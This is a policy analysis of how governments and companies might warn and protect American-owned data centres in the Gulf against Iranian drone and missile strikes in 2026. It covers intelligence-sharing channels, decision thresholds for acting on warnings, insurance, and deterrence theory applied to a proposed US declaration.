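A threat warning tells an operator, in time to act, that a particular kind of attack on a particular place or company is likely. An example would have been a message in late February 2026 that Iran had drones ready to launch at American companies' buildings in the UAE if war began. A strategic assessment doesn't specify when or where an attack will happen. An example might be that in any war with the United States, Iran would probably attack American businesses in the Gulf as well as military bases. A company can use such an assessment to decide where to build, but not whether to send staff home on a given night.

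Companies and governments also exchange large amounts of data about hacking, much of it technical traces such as the internet addresses attackers use or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A company's software can block a listed address seconds after receiving it, without anyone making a decision, but a manager has to decide whether a drone warning justifies stopping work.

Information about hacking and information about armed attacks also come from different sources. Companies often see hacking on their own networks before any government does, so they have information to trade. Preparations for a missile launch show up mainly in satellite images and intercepted communications, most of which governments hold. Data about hacking goes to network security teams, who may work in Seattle, but a missile warning has to reach the person who can evacuate a building in Bahrain, who probably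 works in another department and time zone.

Companies in some industries exchange information about threats through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). An ISAC set up to warn about hacking can cover other threats if its members and the government want it to. Samuel Visner, who chairs the Space ISAC, described its work to a House of Representatives subcommittee (Visner, 2026). It first concentrated on hacking, but its watch centre in Colorado Springs now also follows signal jamming, supply problems and space weather. A similar body for data centres could pass on drone warnings, but only if a government supplied them.

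### What an operator can do with the time

Iran's propeller-driven Shahed drones fly at less than 200 kilometres an hour and take roughly an hour to cross the Gulf, whereas a ballistic missile takes minutes. Radar can therefore give staff time to reach a shelter, but operators need intelligence before the launch to take most other precautions.

| Notice | What the operator can do | What limits it |
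|---|---|---|
| Hours | Evacuate staff, shut servers down in order, redirect customers' traffic, copy small essential records | Large stores of data take too long to copy |
| Days | Copy larger stores abroad, help customers move their work | Spare capacity elsewhere, and customers' consent |
| Weeks | Delay deliveries of servers, reserve capacity abroad, test the moved services | Cost, and doubt about whether the attack will come |

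Copying large amounts of data can take days. Over a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second without interruption, one petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about 22 hours to copy and ten petabytes take more than nine days. If thousands of customers move their data out at once, they compete for the same connections.

An operator often needs its customers' consent before it can move their data to another region. AWS, for example, promises not to move customers' content out of the region they chose unless they agree. Some customers may be unable to agree, because of laws such as a 2019 Emirati one that bars storing patients' records abroad, with some exceptions. An operator that waits for a warning before asking about consent may use up most of the warning time waiting for answers.

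The former federal prosecutor Brian Levine said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) that data centres can do very little to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by a fighter jet. A warning is therefore useful for moving people, data and equipment out before an attack. Operators also need practice, but the same article reported that companies have had few real chances to rehearse switching to another site.

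### When a warning is worth acting on

An operator should act if the chance of an attack is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid:

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose that moving customers' work and holding back equipment would cost a company $30 million and would avoid $150 million of losses in an attack. These precautions are worth their cost if the probability of an attack is above 30/150, or 20%. The building may be worth $1 billion, but its value does not affect this threshold because the company would lose it in an attack either way.

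Late warnings are worth less because the operator has time to save less. If the same $30 million saved only $50 million of losses, the operator should act only when the chance of an attack exceeds 60%. For cheap precautions the threshold can be very low. If evacuating a site for a day costs $200,000 and would save ten lives in an attack, a company that values each life at $10 million should evacuate at any chance above 0.2%. The operator should therefore evacuate staff on warnings that would not justify moving the servers.

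With a threshold of 20%, an operator that acts correctly will often respond to false warnings. If it acts on five warnings, each with a 20% chance of being right, it spends $150 million to save an average of $150 million. Acting on ten warnings with a 10% chance each would cost $300 million and still save an average of $150 million.

How much to trust an alarm also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose a warning service raises the alarm before 80% of attacks, but also in 5% of months without an attack. In a war with a 10% monthly chance of attack, 1,000 months would bring 100 attacks, 80 of them preceded by an alarm, and 45 false alarms. In a tense peace with a 1% monthly chance, the same period would bring eight correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

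| | Tense peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack in a month, before any alarm | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of attack after an alarm | 14% | 64% |
| Average monthly result of spending $30 million on every alarm | Loss of $0.5 million | Gain of $8.3 million |

With the same error rates, the service is therefore worth about $100 million a year to this operator in wartime and nothing in peacetime, when the operator would do better to ignore the alarms or take only cheap precautions. This is a problem for Harding's proposal, because secret intelligence is most useful before a war, when false alarms are most likely to outnumber true ones.

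False alarms do harm beyond the $30 million. Customers who have moved twice for nothing may refuse to move a third time. An accurate warning can also look false afterwards, since an attacker who sees an evacuation may cancel or choose another target. A company that judges its warnings only by whether an attack followed will trust them too little.

The operator's threshold for moving may also be too high for its customers, because its contracts leave them with most of their own losses. If moving would save the operator $150 million and its customers another $450 million in an attack, they would be better off overall if the operator moved at any chance of attack above 5%. At a 10% chance, the operator would still stay put. The two thresholds would be closer if the government paid part of the moving costs or required the operator to pass warnings on to customers.

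### Ukraine's data in 2022

Ukraine had months of strategic warning. American officials began telling allies in the autumn of 2021 that Russia might invade, and by December newspapers were publishing details of the Russian build-up. Ukraine's leaders still publicly doubted a full-scale invasion in early 2022. Much of the government's data was on servers inside the country, as Ukrainian law required.

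On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let government data move to commercial clouds, including those abroad. On the day of the invasion, Amazon staff met Ukraine's ambassador in London and listed the records to save first. The company then sent portable storage devices into Ukraine through Poland. By June, Amazon said, it had moved ten petabytes for ministries, universities and companies. Microsoft, which moved other government systems, reported that Russia had targeted a government data centre in an early cruise missile attack.

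The decision rule explains this sequence fairly well. Changing a law costs almost nothing, so even people who doubted there would be an invasion had reason to do it. Moving whole ministries was expensive and disruptive, and most of that work began only when the chance of attack was no longer in doubt. If parliament had also waited, it would have had to debate the change under bombardment.

Harding's CSIS commentary lists the migration, to sites inside and outside the country, among Ukraine's advantages. The migration is a better argument for preparing early than for sharing secrets, because much of the American intelligence was public by the time parliament voted, and most of the copying happened after the invasion. Ukraine could copy the data that late because enough of its servers survived the first weeks. Its government could also order ministries to move their data, whereas Amazon can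 only advise its customers.

### What companies knew in the Gulf in 2026

No specific government warning to AWS before 1 March is publicly known. The signs that anyone could see gave very uneven notice.

| Public sign | Next reported incident | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| American and Israeli strikes on Iran begin, 28 February | Drones hit or damage three AWS sites, 1 March | About a day |
| Guard-affiliated outlet publishes its target list, 11 March | AWS reports drone disruption in Bahrain, 23 March | Up to 12 days |
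| Revolutionary Guard threatens Amazon by name, about 1 April | Reported attack in Bahrain, by 2 April | A day or less |
| Strike on the Askar site, 18 July | Second strike on Askar, 21 July | Three days |

A customer whose only copy was in the UAE zone mec1-az2 had about a day between the start of the war and the fire. That was long enough to copy a small company's accounts, but not a large bank's records. A warning in mid-February could have helped considerably, provided the customer believed it and was free to send the data elsewhere.

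Customers in Bahrain had until April, when the whole AWS region went offline, to move their data. Amazon has not said why some lost data there, but they may have missed AWS's notices, lacked permission to move it or been unable to reach their files. Additional secret intelligence would not have solved any of these problems.

Threats in the press do not fully replace intelligence. A list of 29 sites with no dates is more like a strategic assessment than a warning, and a company cannot evacuate all its Gulf offices until the war ends. Intelligence that identified one site and one week would have been very useful. Souberbielle, who works for Skopenow, which sells software for searching public data, is more hopeful about open sources. In *The New Front Line*, Souberbielle (2026) argues that threats to data centres first appear as fragments in news reports and social media. That is plausible for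 protests and sabotage, but much less so for a missile crew's orders.

The known advisories from these weeks mostly concerned hacking. In early April, American agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were attacking industrial control equipment. Scott Algeier, who runs the IT industry's information-sharing centre, IT-ISAC, told the House subcommittee that his centre and nine others had published a joint advisory on Iranian attackers. The advisory received very good feedback, but it used only public information, and Algeier thought the government could easily have produced it.

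### American channels for threats abroad

The Overseas Security Advisory Council (OSAC), which the State Department set up in 1985, comes closest to what an American company in the Gulf needs. Through it, embassy security officers and analysts in Washington brief companies, universities and charities on crime, terrorism, unrest and war. Members also meet in local chapters, so Amazon's security manager in Dubai can exchange information with an oil company's. Most of what OSAC circulates is unclassified, so it is easy to pass on but omits the most sensitive details. Membership is generally for American organisations, so Batelco, which runs the building at Askar, would have to get this information from Amazon or Bahrain's authorities.

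A second rule covers private citizens. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, the public learned that the American embassy in Moscow had posted a warning about Pan Am flights for its staff. The State Department now follows a "no double standard" policy. When it warns official Americans about a threat that private Americans also face, it should give both groups the same or similar information. Amazon's American staff in Bahrain should hear of a threat to the district where embassy families live, but the policy does not cover a threat to a single data centre that diplomats don't visit.

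The intelligence agencies have a broader duty to warn. Under a 2015 directive, an agency that obtains credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or those responsible for protecting the victim. The victim need not be American, and the duty extends to threats against a place of business. A planned strike on a staffed data centre would probably qualify. But the directive protects people, so an agency could meet its duty by giving an hour's notice to evacuate, even if it had known about the strike for a week and the operator needed three days to copy the data.

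Agencies may also waive the duty to warn if doing so would unduly endanger sources, intelligence methods or military operations. Both exceptions could easily have applied in February 2026. Telling Amazon which weekend to expect Iranian retaliation would have come close to revealing when the American strikes would begin.

Security clearances solve less of the problem than Harding implies. A cleared employee may read a secret report, usually in a secure room, but may not repeat it to an uncleared colleague. The people who would evacuate a data centre in Bahrain, redirect its network traffic and call its customers are mostly uncleared, and many are not American. The usual remedy is a "tearline", a version of the report with a lower classification that leaves out how the government got the information. An agency could shorten this to an instruction, such as keeping staff away from a site until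 Thursday.

### Channels built for hacking

The main American law on sharing information with industry is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress passed it after discussing with interested groups how companies and the government could pool what they knew about threats. The act covers "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures" (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*) and limits companies' legal liability for sharing them. It also exempts the shared material from freedom-of-information requests and preserves legal privilege.

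The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for a few months at a time. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, but banks and utilities want one that lasts until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The Trump administration also wants a multi-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will not agree to one without a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). On 8 December the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend the Act again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). Democrats take over the committee in January, so Paul's objection may soon matter less.

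This dispute has little direct effect on missile warnings, because the government can warn a company about a missile without the Act. The Act mainly protects companies that share data about hacking, and is not meant to cover a report that a drone has circled a data centre.

Another channel, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, did cover physical danger. It gave officials and companies legal protection to discuss weaknesses in both networks and buildings. The Department of Homeland Security disbanded it in March 2025, and Algeier said that most joint work with the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then stopped. The forum did not exist during the most dangerous months in the Gulf. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported a replacement in July 2026. It lacks the old council's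 liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Companies can meet officials again, but their lawyers may advise them to say less.

The White House also wants an information-sharing centre for artificial intelligence. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office to create one, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Seven months later a CISA official could give no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centres instead. IT-ISAC is one of those centres and so has an interest in the outcome, but a new centre would have to recruit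 members and build trust from nothing.

The administration has also started other groups. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) described one in which AI developers and providers of essential services would exchange information on security flaws in software. The White House also had an AI task force by November. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussion of the task force, and quoted experts who feared the group would struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. All these bodies concentrate on AI and hacking, and none is known to be responsible for warning data centres in places such as Manama about drones.

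### Whether to make data centres a critical infrastructure sector

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and communications, and assigns each to at least one federal agency, which is supposed to identify dangers to the sector, share information with its companies and help when something goes wrong. Data centres have no sector of their own. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told the House subcommittee on 29 April 2026 that they fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. CISA is responsible for both.

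Three of the four witnesses at that hearing favoured a change, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Robert Mayer of the telecoms association USTelecom saw a benefit in a separate coordinating council for data centres. Montgomery suggested a single sector for data centres and cloud providers, since the same companies own much of both. Visner agreed that the country had to treat data centres as critical infrastructure. Algeier took no position on a new sector, but said that existing discussions already covered data centres and that IT-ISAC had a special group for them.

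In writing, Montgomery made a more modest recommendation, that Congress should first require CISA to explain where data centres now fit and then consider whether they need more support. That is a sensible order, because the public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a later paper from the American Security Project, a research group, goes further and calls for AI data centres to become the 17th sector. It argues that no agency is now responsible for analysing new dangers to them or leading the response to an attack.

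Designation as critical infrastructure would give companies emergency help, security software and threat intelligence prepared for them, often free, according to Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The article covers a proposal by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation for a wider AI sector that would include data centres and be led by CISA. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expected departments to fight over who would lead it.

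CISA may not have the staff to deliver those benefits. Montgomery cited the agency's own estimate that 40% of posts in key areas were vacant, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by another $707 million. CISA had wanted to meet IT-ISAC's data centre group to study which services depend on which sites, but the team had to go home when the government shut down. The FBI, by contrast, had increased its contact with operators about physical and digital threats, and its Northern Virginia office spoke regularly with IT-ISAC members, Bloomberg Government reported. Operators there could therefore already share information with the FBI without a new sector being created.

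Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The government promised them a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies and better coordination with the emergency services. An authority within MI5, the domestic security service, advises companies on physical protection, while a separate centre deals with hacking. This division of responsibilities is clearer than the American one, but no armed attack has tested it, and the public cannot tell whether operators now receive better warnings.

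Both countries' designations concern infrastructure at home, so neither solves the problem in the Gulf. The American Security Project found no legal framework that defines what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites abroad. Creating a new sector could improve Amazon's access to officials in Washington, and some of what they told the company might reach Dubai. Giving OSAC or the regional military command an explicit duty to alert operators would be more useful for warnings about the Gulf.

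### Why governments hold back

Harding's complaint that sharing is thin, inconsistent or late has some independent support. Algeier said that CISA's main programme for working with industry sent useful alerts about particular incidents but had never included IT-ISAC in joint work with other sectors. Mayer credited another programme, the Enduring Security Framework, with giving telecoms companies insights they could not have obtained themselves. All three want more from the government, but their examples concern hacking, and none identifies a missile or drone warning that officials had and failed to pass on.

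Officials have good reason to be careful about sharing warnings. If Iran learned that Amazon had evacuated a data centre just before an attack, it would look for an informant or a broken code. Losing that source could prevent later warnings, including warnings to soldiers. A tearline removes the source from what the operator reads, but an enemy could still infer that a source exists from how the operator reacts. Broad alerts and frequent drills would help, because an evacuation would then reveal less. But each drill costs money, and frequent drills bring back the problem of false alarms.

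Priority access to intelligence also favours some companies over others. An operator that learns of a war two weeks early can reserve the spare computing capacity in Europe before its competitors know they need it. Its managers might also be tempted to trade shares on the information, which would be illegal. The danger is greatest with strategic intelligence because it stays commercially valuable for a long time. A specific warning should go to every operator at risk in the area, whatever its nationality or size, as the duty to warn already implies for threats to life.

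Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a hyperscale operator has to tell many people before it can act on a warning. Thousands of customers would notice an urgent request to move their workloads out of a region, and the news would quickly reach journalists. Foreign staff, such as an engineer in Bahrain, may also feel bound to tell the host government, and Washington may not want to share the intelligence with it. But the host government runs the air defences and the fire service, so withholding the warning from it could lead to deaths.

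These objections are strong reasons not to share intelligence widely, but they apply much less to warnings limited to what to do and when. An agency could agree a few alert levels with operators in advance. Companies would check their backups and contact lists at the lowest level, delay deliveries and ask customers to copy essential records at the next, and evacuate at the highest. Each message would then need only a place, a level and a time. Companies would get less information than Harding wants, but staff without clearances could use it immediately.

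### What companies can give in return

Companies sometimes see the first signs of war themselves. Hours before Russian troops entered Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft found destructive software on Ukrainian networks and alerted the government in Kyiv. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers attacked a commercial satellite network that Ukraine used. Somebody probing the cooling controls of a Gulf data centre might be preparing for a strike, although ordinary criminals also probe such systems.

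After an attack, operators can report which cables, pumps and generators failed, so that others can protect theirs. They can also tell governments which hospitals or payment systems depend on a site, information a military command needs before deciding what to defend. But the American Security Project notes that operators rarely report unauthorised physical entry because they aren't required to, so nobody knows how common it is.

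Companies withhold information partly because they fear disclosure. Algeier asked who would volunteer sensitive security information if the public could then request it from the government. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information about physical weaknesses that companies give to the Department of Homeland Security, so the gap in protection is smaller than the trouble over the 2015 Act suggests. But the 2002 Act cannot stop a rival government from noticing that a company is sharing information with the American government. A company that passes information about Iranian drones to the American military gives Iran one more reason to call the company part of the war effort.

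### Whether insurers could use any of it

Insurers could make some use of unclassified strategic assessments. In marine insurance, a committee of London underwriters already publishes a list of dangerous waters, and shipowners usually have to notify their insurers before a ship enters them. A list of dangerous areas for data centres could work in the same way, with extra conditions on backups for sites in those areas.

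Secret warnings would complicate an operator's insurance. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, a company that buys commercial cover must disclose the material facts its senior managers know. If Amazon's head of security learned from a classified briefing that an attack was likely, and the company then bought war cover in London, it might have to choose between breaking its secrecy obligations and risking its claim. Operators that receive classified briefings should therefore arrange their cover well before a crisis, and the insurance policy should state how it treats classified knowledge.

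Insurance can also discourage an operator from acting. In the earlier example, moving work and equipment costs $30 million and saves $150 million if an attack comes. If a policy would pay $120 million of that loss, the operator saves only $30 million by moving, so the probability of attack at which moving is worthwhile rises from 20% to 100%. Marine policies have long addressed this problem with a "sue and labour" clause, under which the insurer repays reasonable spending to prevent an insured loss. If the insurer repaid 80% of the moving costs, the same share as it would pay of the loss, the operator would spend $6 million to save $30 million and the threshold would return to 20%. A state insurance scheme could adopt such a clause without seeing any intelligence.

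## Deterring attacks by threatening retaliation

Even with a perfect warning, an operator can save only what it can move, which excludes the building. Harding's deterrence proposal aims to stop an enemy from ordering the attack. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by changing what it expects to gain or lose. Around 1960 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of doing this. Deterrence by punishment threatens to make the attacker suffer afterwards, while deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed or to achieve much. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, applies the distinction to NATO, which doubted it could stop a Soviet invasion and relied heavily on the threat of nuclear punishment.

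Harding's declaration would be extended deterrence, a threat to retaliate for attacks on someone or something outside the threatening state's territory. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies readily believe a country will fight for its own territory, but need convincing that it will fight for anything abroad. That problem would apply to an American company's data centre in Bahrain, which is also private property.

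### What an attacker weighs

An attacker that compares costs and benefits will strike if

*s* × *G* > *r* × *H*

Here *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* is the gain from success, *r* is the chance of retaliation and *H* is the added harm from retaliation. The reference article *Deterrence theory* gives the same comparison from the defender's side, where the threat works if the expected harm is greater than the expected gain.

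Suppose that destroying a data centre is worth 10 units to the attacker and that the attack has a 60% chance of success. The attacker puts the chance of retaliation at 50%. In peacetime, retaliation would do the attacker 20 units of harm, but in a war already under way it would add only 5 units to the harm the attacker is suffering anyway.

| | Peacetime | War already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 60% × 10 = 6 | 60% × 10 = 6 |
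| Expected added harm | 50% × 20 = 10 | 50% × 5 = 2.5 |
| Attacker's best choice | Hold back | Strike |

The peacetime threat works as long as the attacker thinks the chance of retaliation is above 30%. In the war, making the threat more believable would not help, because even certain retaliation would add only 5 to the attacker's losses, which is less than the expected gain of 6.

Only harm that the attacker could avoid by holding back counts towards *H*, so the defender has to pair the threat with a promise of restraint. Suppose the defender has so far spared the attacker's power stations, and losing them would be a harm of 20 to the attacker. If the attacker thinks that striking the data centre would raise the chance of losing them from 10% to 50%, the strike adds an expected harm of 8 (40% of 20), and the threat works even during a war. If the attacker thinks the chance is already 40%,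 a strike that raises it to 50% adds only 2. A defender at war therefore has to leave something valuable untouched and convince the enemy that it will stay that way unless the data centre is attacked.

### Why a threat could add little in the Gulf

*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) described the strikes on Amazon as retaliation for the bombing of Iran. ACLED's *Middle East Overview* (2026) counts more than 3,000 American and Israeli strikes across all 31 Iranian provinces by early April. A separate reprisal for the burnt servers would have made little difference to Iran.

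Iran was also carrying out threats of its own. Its attacks on energy sites in the Gulf peaked at the start of the war and again after Israel struck refineries in Tehran on 7 March and the South Pars gas field on 18 March. After Israel bombed Iranian steel plants, Iran attacked aluminium factories in Bahrain and the UAE. The attacks on energy sites fell when President Trump announced that negotiations were under way. Iran's choice of targets therefore depended on what its enemies did, as deterrence requires, but the talks seem to have had more effect than the threats. The evidence is weak, because Iran was losing weapons at the same time, which could also have reduced its attacks.

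On 21 March Trump threatened to attack Iran's power stations if it did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz within two days. Strikes on critical civilian infrastructure had been fairly limited until then, so this was the kind of threat that can work in wartime. But deterrence by punishment worked for Iran instead. Iran warned that it would do the same to the Gulf states, and ACLED's analyst Luca Nevola concluded that the warning pushed Washington towards negotiations.

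Harding's declaration would be a stronger deterrent before a war, when a hostile government still has its power stations, ports and leaders to lose. But that is also when an open attack is least likely. Iran had not bombed an American company's data centre before February 2026.

### Making a threat believable

In 1954 the Eisenhower administration threatened general nuclear war in response to even minor aggression against American allies. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) recounts that Schelling saw this threat would be suicidal to carry out, so the Soviet Union might expect the United States to abandon the ally instead. Schelling's solution was for a government to tie its own hands, leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". It could sign a treaty that would be humiliating to break, or station a few soldiers as a tripwire where an attack would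 kill them, as the United States did in West Berlin. A data centre makes a poor tripwire because few people work there and an attack may kill nobody.

James Fearon, a political scientist, explained how a public threat can tie a leader's hands. Leaders who make a threat and then back down pay an audience cost, such as a loss of support at home. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, models a crisis in four steps. A challenger makes a threat, a defender answers with a threat of its own, the challenger decides whether to act, and the defender decides whether to fight. Leaving aside any military advantage from having prepared, the defender fights at the last step if

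*c* < *a* + *k*

where *c* is the cost of fighting, *a* is the value of what the challenger would take or destroy, and *k* is the audience cost of backing down. If a war would cost the defender 10 and the data centre is worth 3, the audience cost has to be more than 7. If the challenger threatened the defender's capital city, *a* alone would exceed 10 and the defender would fight even if it had never said so. A threat to fight over a data centre thus rests mostly on what a president would lose by failing to keep it.

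Americans might not much mind losing a data centre. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they voted for all but one of 41 local ballot measures to restrict AI data centres in November 2026. When an Iranian official threatened such sites later that month, people on social media jokingly supplied the addresses of ones near their homes. Jokes are weak evidence, and voters who don't want a data centre next door may still be angry if a foreign army bombs an American company. But neither a president nor an enemy could be sure of that anger.

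Governments can also show that they care by spending money in advance. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) calls this "sinking costs" and compares it with "tying hands". In the paper's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war. Harding's declaration would tie a government's hands, while stationing an air defence battery beside a data centre would sink costs and also make an attack less likely to succeed.

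Reiter doubts that governments make commitments they cannot escape, arguing that American leaders throughout the Cold War kept ways of avoiding a war they might not want, even while their promises sounded absolute. If so, any declaration Washington adopted would probably contain a way out, and an adversary would look for it.

### The proposed declaration

#### Leaving the companies unnamed

Harding recommends in a CSIS commentary that Washington not specify which companies it would protect. Suppose, with the peacetime numbers above, that the United States would retaliate half the time for a company it considered critical and never for any other. If Iran thought there was a 40% chance that the United States considered a data centre's owner critical, it would put the chance of retaliation at 20%. The expected harm would be 4, less than the expected gain of 6, so the threat would not deter Iran.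 For the threat to work, Iran would have to think there was more than a 60% chance that the owner was considered critical.

Naming the companies would raise the expected harm for their sites to 10, but an enemy would also learn which sites it could hit safely. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, described an American defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded in June. Historians still argue about whether the speech contributed to the invasion, but officials have been wary of such lists since.

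Washington could instead be clear about the kind of site it would protect and vague about its response. President Trump's September 2025 order on Qatar, published in the Federal Register as *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (2025), comes close to this. Under the order, the United States will regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. It will respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", which may be diplomatic, economic or, if necessary, military. Harding's proposal is vague about the assets and definite about the force, which is worse because an enemy can start with a doubtful target and Washington can decide afterwards that the target did not count.

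#### Decisive force at the first test

The attacker chooses how to test the threat first and may start small, for example by using a drone to break a single cooling unit. Data centres can also be damaged when nobody aimed at them. Long War Journal's *Despite ceasefire, Iran and its militias continue attacking regional states* (2026) reported that in early April debris from missiles and drones that Gulf air defences had shot down damaged ports, energy sites and telecoms facilities. Harding's policy would force Washington either to answer minor damage with extensive violence or to reveal that it was bluffing. A failed bluff over a data centre might also make enemies doubt more important promises, such as those to treaty allies.

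The US government has usually preferred to let small attacks pass. In May 2026, about a month into a ceasefire, a drone started a small fire on a ship off Qatar and the UAE blamed Iran. The Trump administration maintained that the ceasefire was still in effect, according to Magdy (2026). This response was a sensible way to avoid returning to war over a small fire, and a policy of decisive force would have ruled it out.

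A threat to retaliate against a nuclear-armed state would be even harder to believe. In August 2025 Russian missiles hit a factory in western Ukraine owned by the American electronics manufacturer Flex, and the United States did not retaliate with force. Even if Washington had announced in advance that it would treat such a strike as an attack on the United States, a war with Russia would have been no more attractive.

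Retaliation can also lead to more attacks on the assets it is meant to protect. If the United States bombed Iran in response to damage to one data centre in the UAE, Iran could respond by attacking the others. The operator and the host government might therefore prefer no retaliation. The Gulf states favoured de-escalation through the first weeks of the war, even while Iranian missiles were hitting them. *The Future of the Gulf's Security Order* (Alhenaki, 2026) found that they were angry at the American and Israeli approach and exposed to Iran's response.

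#### Being drawn into other wars

Scholars of alliances call it entrapment when an ally drags a state into a war it does not want. A company could also draw a state into war without meaning to. Amazon and Microsoft choose sites based on customers, power supply and taxes, and a declaration covering their assets everywhere would extend an American military commitment to every site they chose.

In October 2026 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement that controls much of Yemen, struck Riyadh's main airport repeatedly and killed 12 people in one attack, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). If one of those missiles had hit an American-owned data centre in the city, the strike would have counted as an attack on the United States under Harding's declaration, even though it was part of a Saudi–Houthi war. Washington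 could reduce this risk by covering only sites it had approved beforehand, which would also let it demand proper backups in return.

Harding's declaration also raises a constitutional problem. The Senate has long held that the president cannot promise to use force on behalf of others without a treaty, a statute or a resolution of both houses. A president could issue such a declaration alone, as Trump did for Qatar, but the next president could withdraw it in a day.

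### Whether a state that insures the asset has more reason to retaliate

If the US government had insured a campus and owed $3.15 billion after an attack, as in the earlier worked example, retaliation wouldn't recover that money. It could save the government money only by preventing later claims. If bombing the attacker cut the chance of a second claim of the same size by 30 percentage points, it would save $945 million on average.

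Fighting usually costs more than that. Axios' *U.S. security guarantee for Qatar sparks jealousy and confusion* (2025) cites an estimate by the Costs of War project that the United States spent between $9.6 billion and $12 billion on military operations in Yemen, Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East from October 2023 to September 2025. A government that considered only its costs as an insurer would often pay the claim and stay out of the war. The payment might also make the company less likely to lobby for a response.

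Insurance could still influence what an enemy believes. *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984) examined 54 cases and found that extended deterrence succeeded more often where the defender had close economic and political ties with the state it was protecting. A formal alliance made no consistent difference. An insurance policy is a kind of economic tie, but a very small one compared with the trade between two countries.

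Insurance also gives the attacker a new gain, because each insured building it destroys takes money from the US Treasury. If this raised the attacker's gain from 10 to 12, the peacetime threat would need a 36% chance of retaliation to work, up from 30%. On balance, insurance gives a state a reason to want fewer attacks, but the state can reduce them more cheaply by requiring backups than by going to war.

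### How such threats have worked before

#### Fifty-eight crises between states

The best-known statistical test is *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), by the political scientist Paul Huth. It examined 58 crises, the earliest from 1885, in which one state threatened another and a third threatened to fight in defence of the target. Huth used probit analysis, which estimates how different conditions change the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether the potential attacker held back. The third state's threat succeeded in roughly three cases out of five.

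Deterrence worked better where the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory or followed a policy of reciprocity, matching the other side's firmness and concessions. It failed more often where the defender had earlier backed down from the same opponent or had refused to give any ground. The finding on reciprocity counts against Harding's "decisive force", which would deliberately go beyond matching the attack.

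This success rate is not a reliable guide for data centres, because the threats in these crises protected states and territories rather than a company's buildings. The sample also leaves out every threat that prevented a crisis from arising. Fearon calls this general deterrence, as distinct from immediate deterrence, in which the challenger has already made a threat and the defender tries to stop it from going further.

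Fearon reanalysed the 58 cases with this distinction in mind. In the 19 where the balance of forces favoured the defender by more than the average, deterrence succeeded 16 times. This is less encouraging for the United States than it looks, because most of those challengers were weak states testing a great power's commitment to a distant interest, as when Guatemala threatened Belize, which Britain defended. Fearon argues that weak states tend to pick issues on which they doubt the great power's interest, and retreat once it shows that it cares. Iran was already at war in March 2026, rather than probing American interest.

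Fearon's theory also implies that a clear commitment deters opponents who were only half-serious, so those who challenge it anyway tend to be determined. Harding's "first test" of a declaration would therefore probably come from an enemy that had already considered American retaliation and decided to accept it.

#### Kuwaiti tankers, 1987–88

During the Iran–Iraq war, Iran attacked ships trading with Kuwait, which was helping Iraq. In 1987 the United States put 11 Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag and escorted them with warships. Changing the flag committed the United States, in Schelling's sense, to respond to attacks on these tankers, because they were now American ships.

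American naval escorts did not completely stop attacks on tankers in the Persian Gulf. A mine damaged the tanker *Bridgeton* on the first convoy in July 1987. In October a missile hit the *Sea Isle City* in Kuwaiti waters, where the tanker had no escort, and American forces retaliated by destroying Iranian oil platforms that were serving as military posts. After another mine nearly sank an American frigate in April 1988, the US Navy destroyed two more platforms and sank or crippled several Iranian vessels in a day. Iran's navy was much less active afterwards.

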